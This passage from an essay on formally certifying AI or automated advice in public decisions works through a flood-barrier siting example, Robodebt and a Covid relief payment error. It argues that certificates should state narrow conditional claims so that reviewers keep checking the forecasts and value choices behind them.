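People who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about the decision. A household at B is three times as likely to be flooded as one at A. If the agency aimed to help those at greatest risk, it would choose B whether the risk there was 3 or 3.5 percent. Citizens can check whether an elected council adopted that aim and whether the agency applied it consistently, but these checks don't prove that the aim is right.

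Some inputs belong to more than one category. The figure of $100,000 per home may come from past repair bills, which are recorded facts. Using it to estimate damage from the next flood is a forecast, and leaving out deaths and distress is a value judgment.

Rather than certify either total, the agency could more usefully certify that, with these inputs, A is the better choice exactly when its yearly risk is more than 0.3 times B's. If A's risk is 1 percent, for example, A is better as long as B's is below 3.33 percent. A proof of this statement holds whatever the true risks are, and people can see from it that the dispute is about B's risk. If the experts can say only that B's risk is between 2.5 and 4 percent, the calculation can't settle which site is better.

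### "No certificate, no action"

A government could refuse to act on an AI system's advice unless the system supplied a certificate. If the certificate had to cover the whole decision, the flood agency could not build a barrier, because nobody can prove that the forecast or the aim is right. The agency would then fail to prevent at least $1.0 million of damage a year. Choosing the wrong site would cost only $100,000 a year if the risk at B is 3 percent, or $50,000 if it is 3.5 percent. Doing nothing would save the cost of the barrier, but nobody could certify that this was the right decision either.

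The rule looks much better for Robodebt. If the government had needed proof of each person's fortnightly income before sending a debt notice, it would have missed some real overpayments but spared hundreds of thousands of people from false debts. Requiring a certificate makes most sense when the government wants to take something from a person and can wait. It makes much less sense for emergency benefits, because people in chaotic circumstances often have the most trouble documenting them.

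If the certificate could cover only part of a decision, officials would have a reason to favour whatever is easy to measure, which can distort the result. Bae's program used revenue and assets, which appear in annual reports, but did not test whether a company was independent of larger ones. It classified 136 of 333 yearly records from companies in designated business groups as small or medium-sized, while the companies themselves claimed that status in only 12. A flood agency that counts only dollars could similarly overlook a town where many residents are too frail to evacuate.

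The rule would also give more power to whoever sets the premises. An official who preferred site B would only need to raise its estimated risk from 3 to 3.5 percent, a figure the flood records could not rule out. Lobbyists would have more reason to influence the flood model than the final decision. The agency could make this harder by committing to a model before anyone knew which site its estimates supported, as researchers fix their plans before a drug trial.

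Kallel and El Louadi extend their argument about certified mathematics to financial models and compliance rules. They warn against reporting a successful automatic check as though it settled a question of meaning.

### Is it worth checking only part of a decision?

The best argument for partial checking is that simple errors can do great harm. Merigoux and colleagues cite a mistake in the program that sent out US Covid-19 relief payments. Nearly a million people received the wrong amount or nothing because of it. A faithful program and an automatic check could prevent many errors like this at little cost per case. They would also make favouritism harder and leave officials and courts more time for the questions that need judgment.

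The main danger is that people will trust the whole decision because a computer has certified part of it. Suppose 20 percent of an agency's decisions are wrong, 2 percent because of errors in arithmetic or rule-following and 18 percent because of bad premises. Perfect certificates would reduce the total to 18 percent. But if reviewers then checked the premises less carefully, and the share of decisions with bad premises rose to 21 percent, the agency would make more mistakes than before.

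That danger is a good reason to word certificates narrowly and to spend some of the time they save on reviewing premises. If a certificate reads "site A is the right choice", people may stop asking questions. With the wording "site A prevents more damage if the yearly risk at B is below 3.33 percent", they can see that the risk at B still needs checking. The agency can publish its risk estimate beside the certificate, with the forecasters' names and past record, and let the elected council choose the aim.
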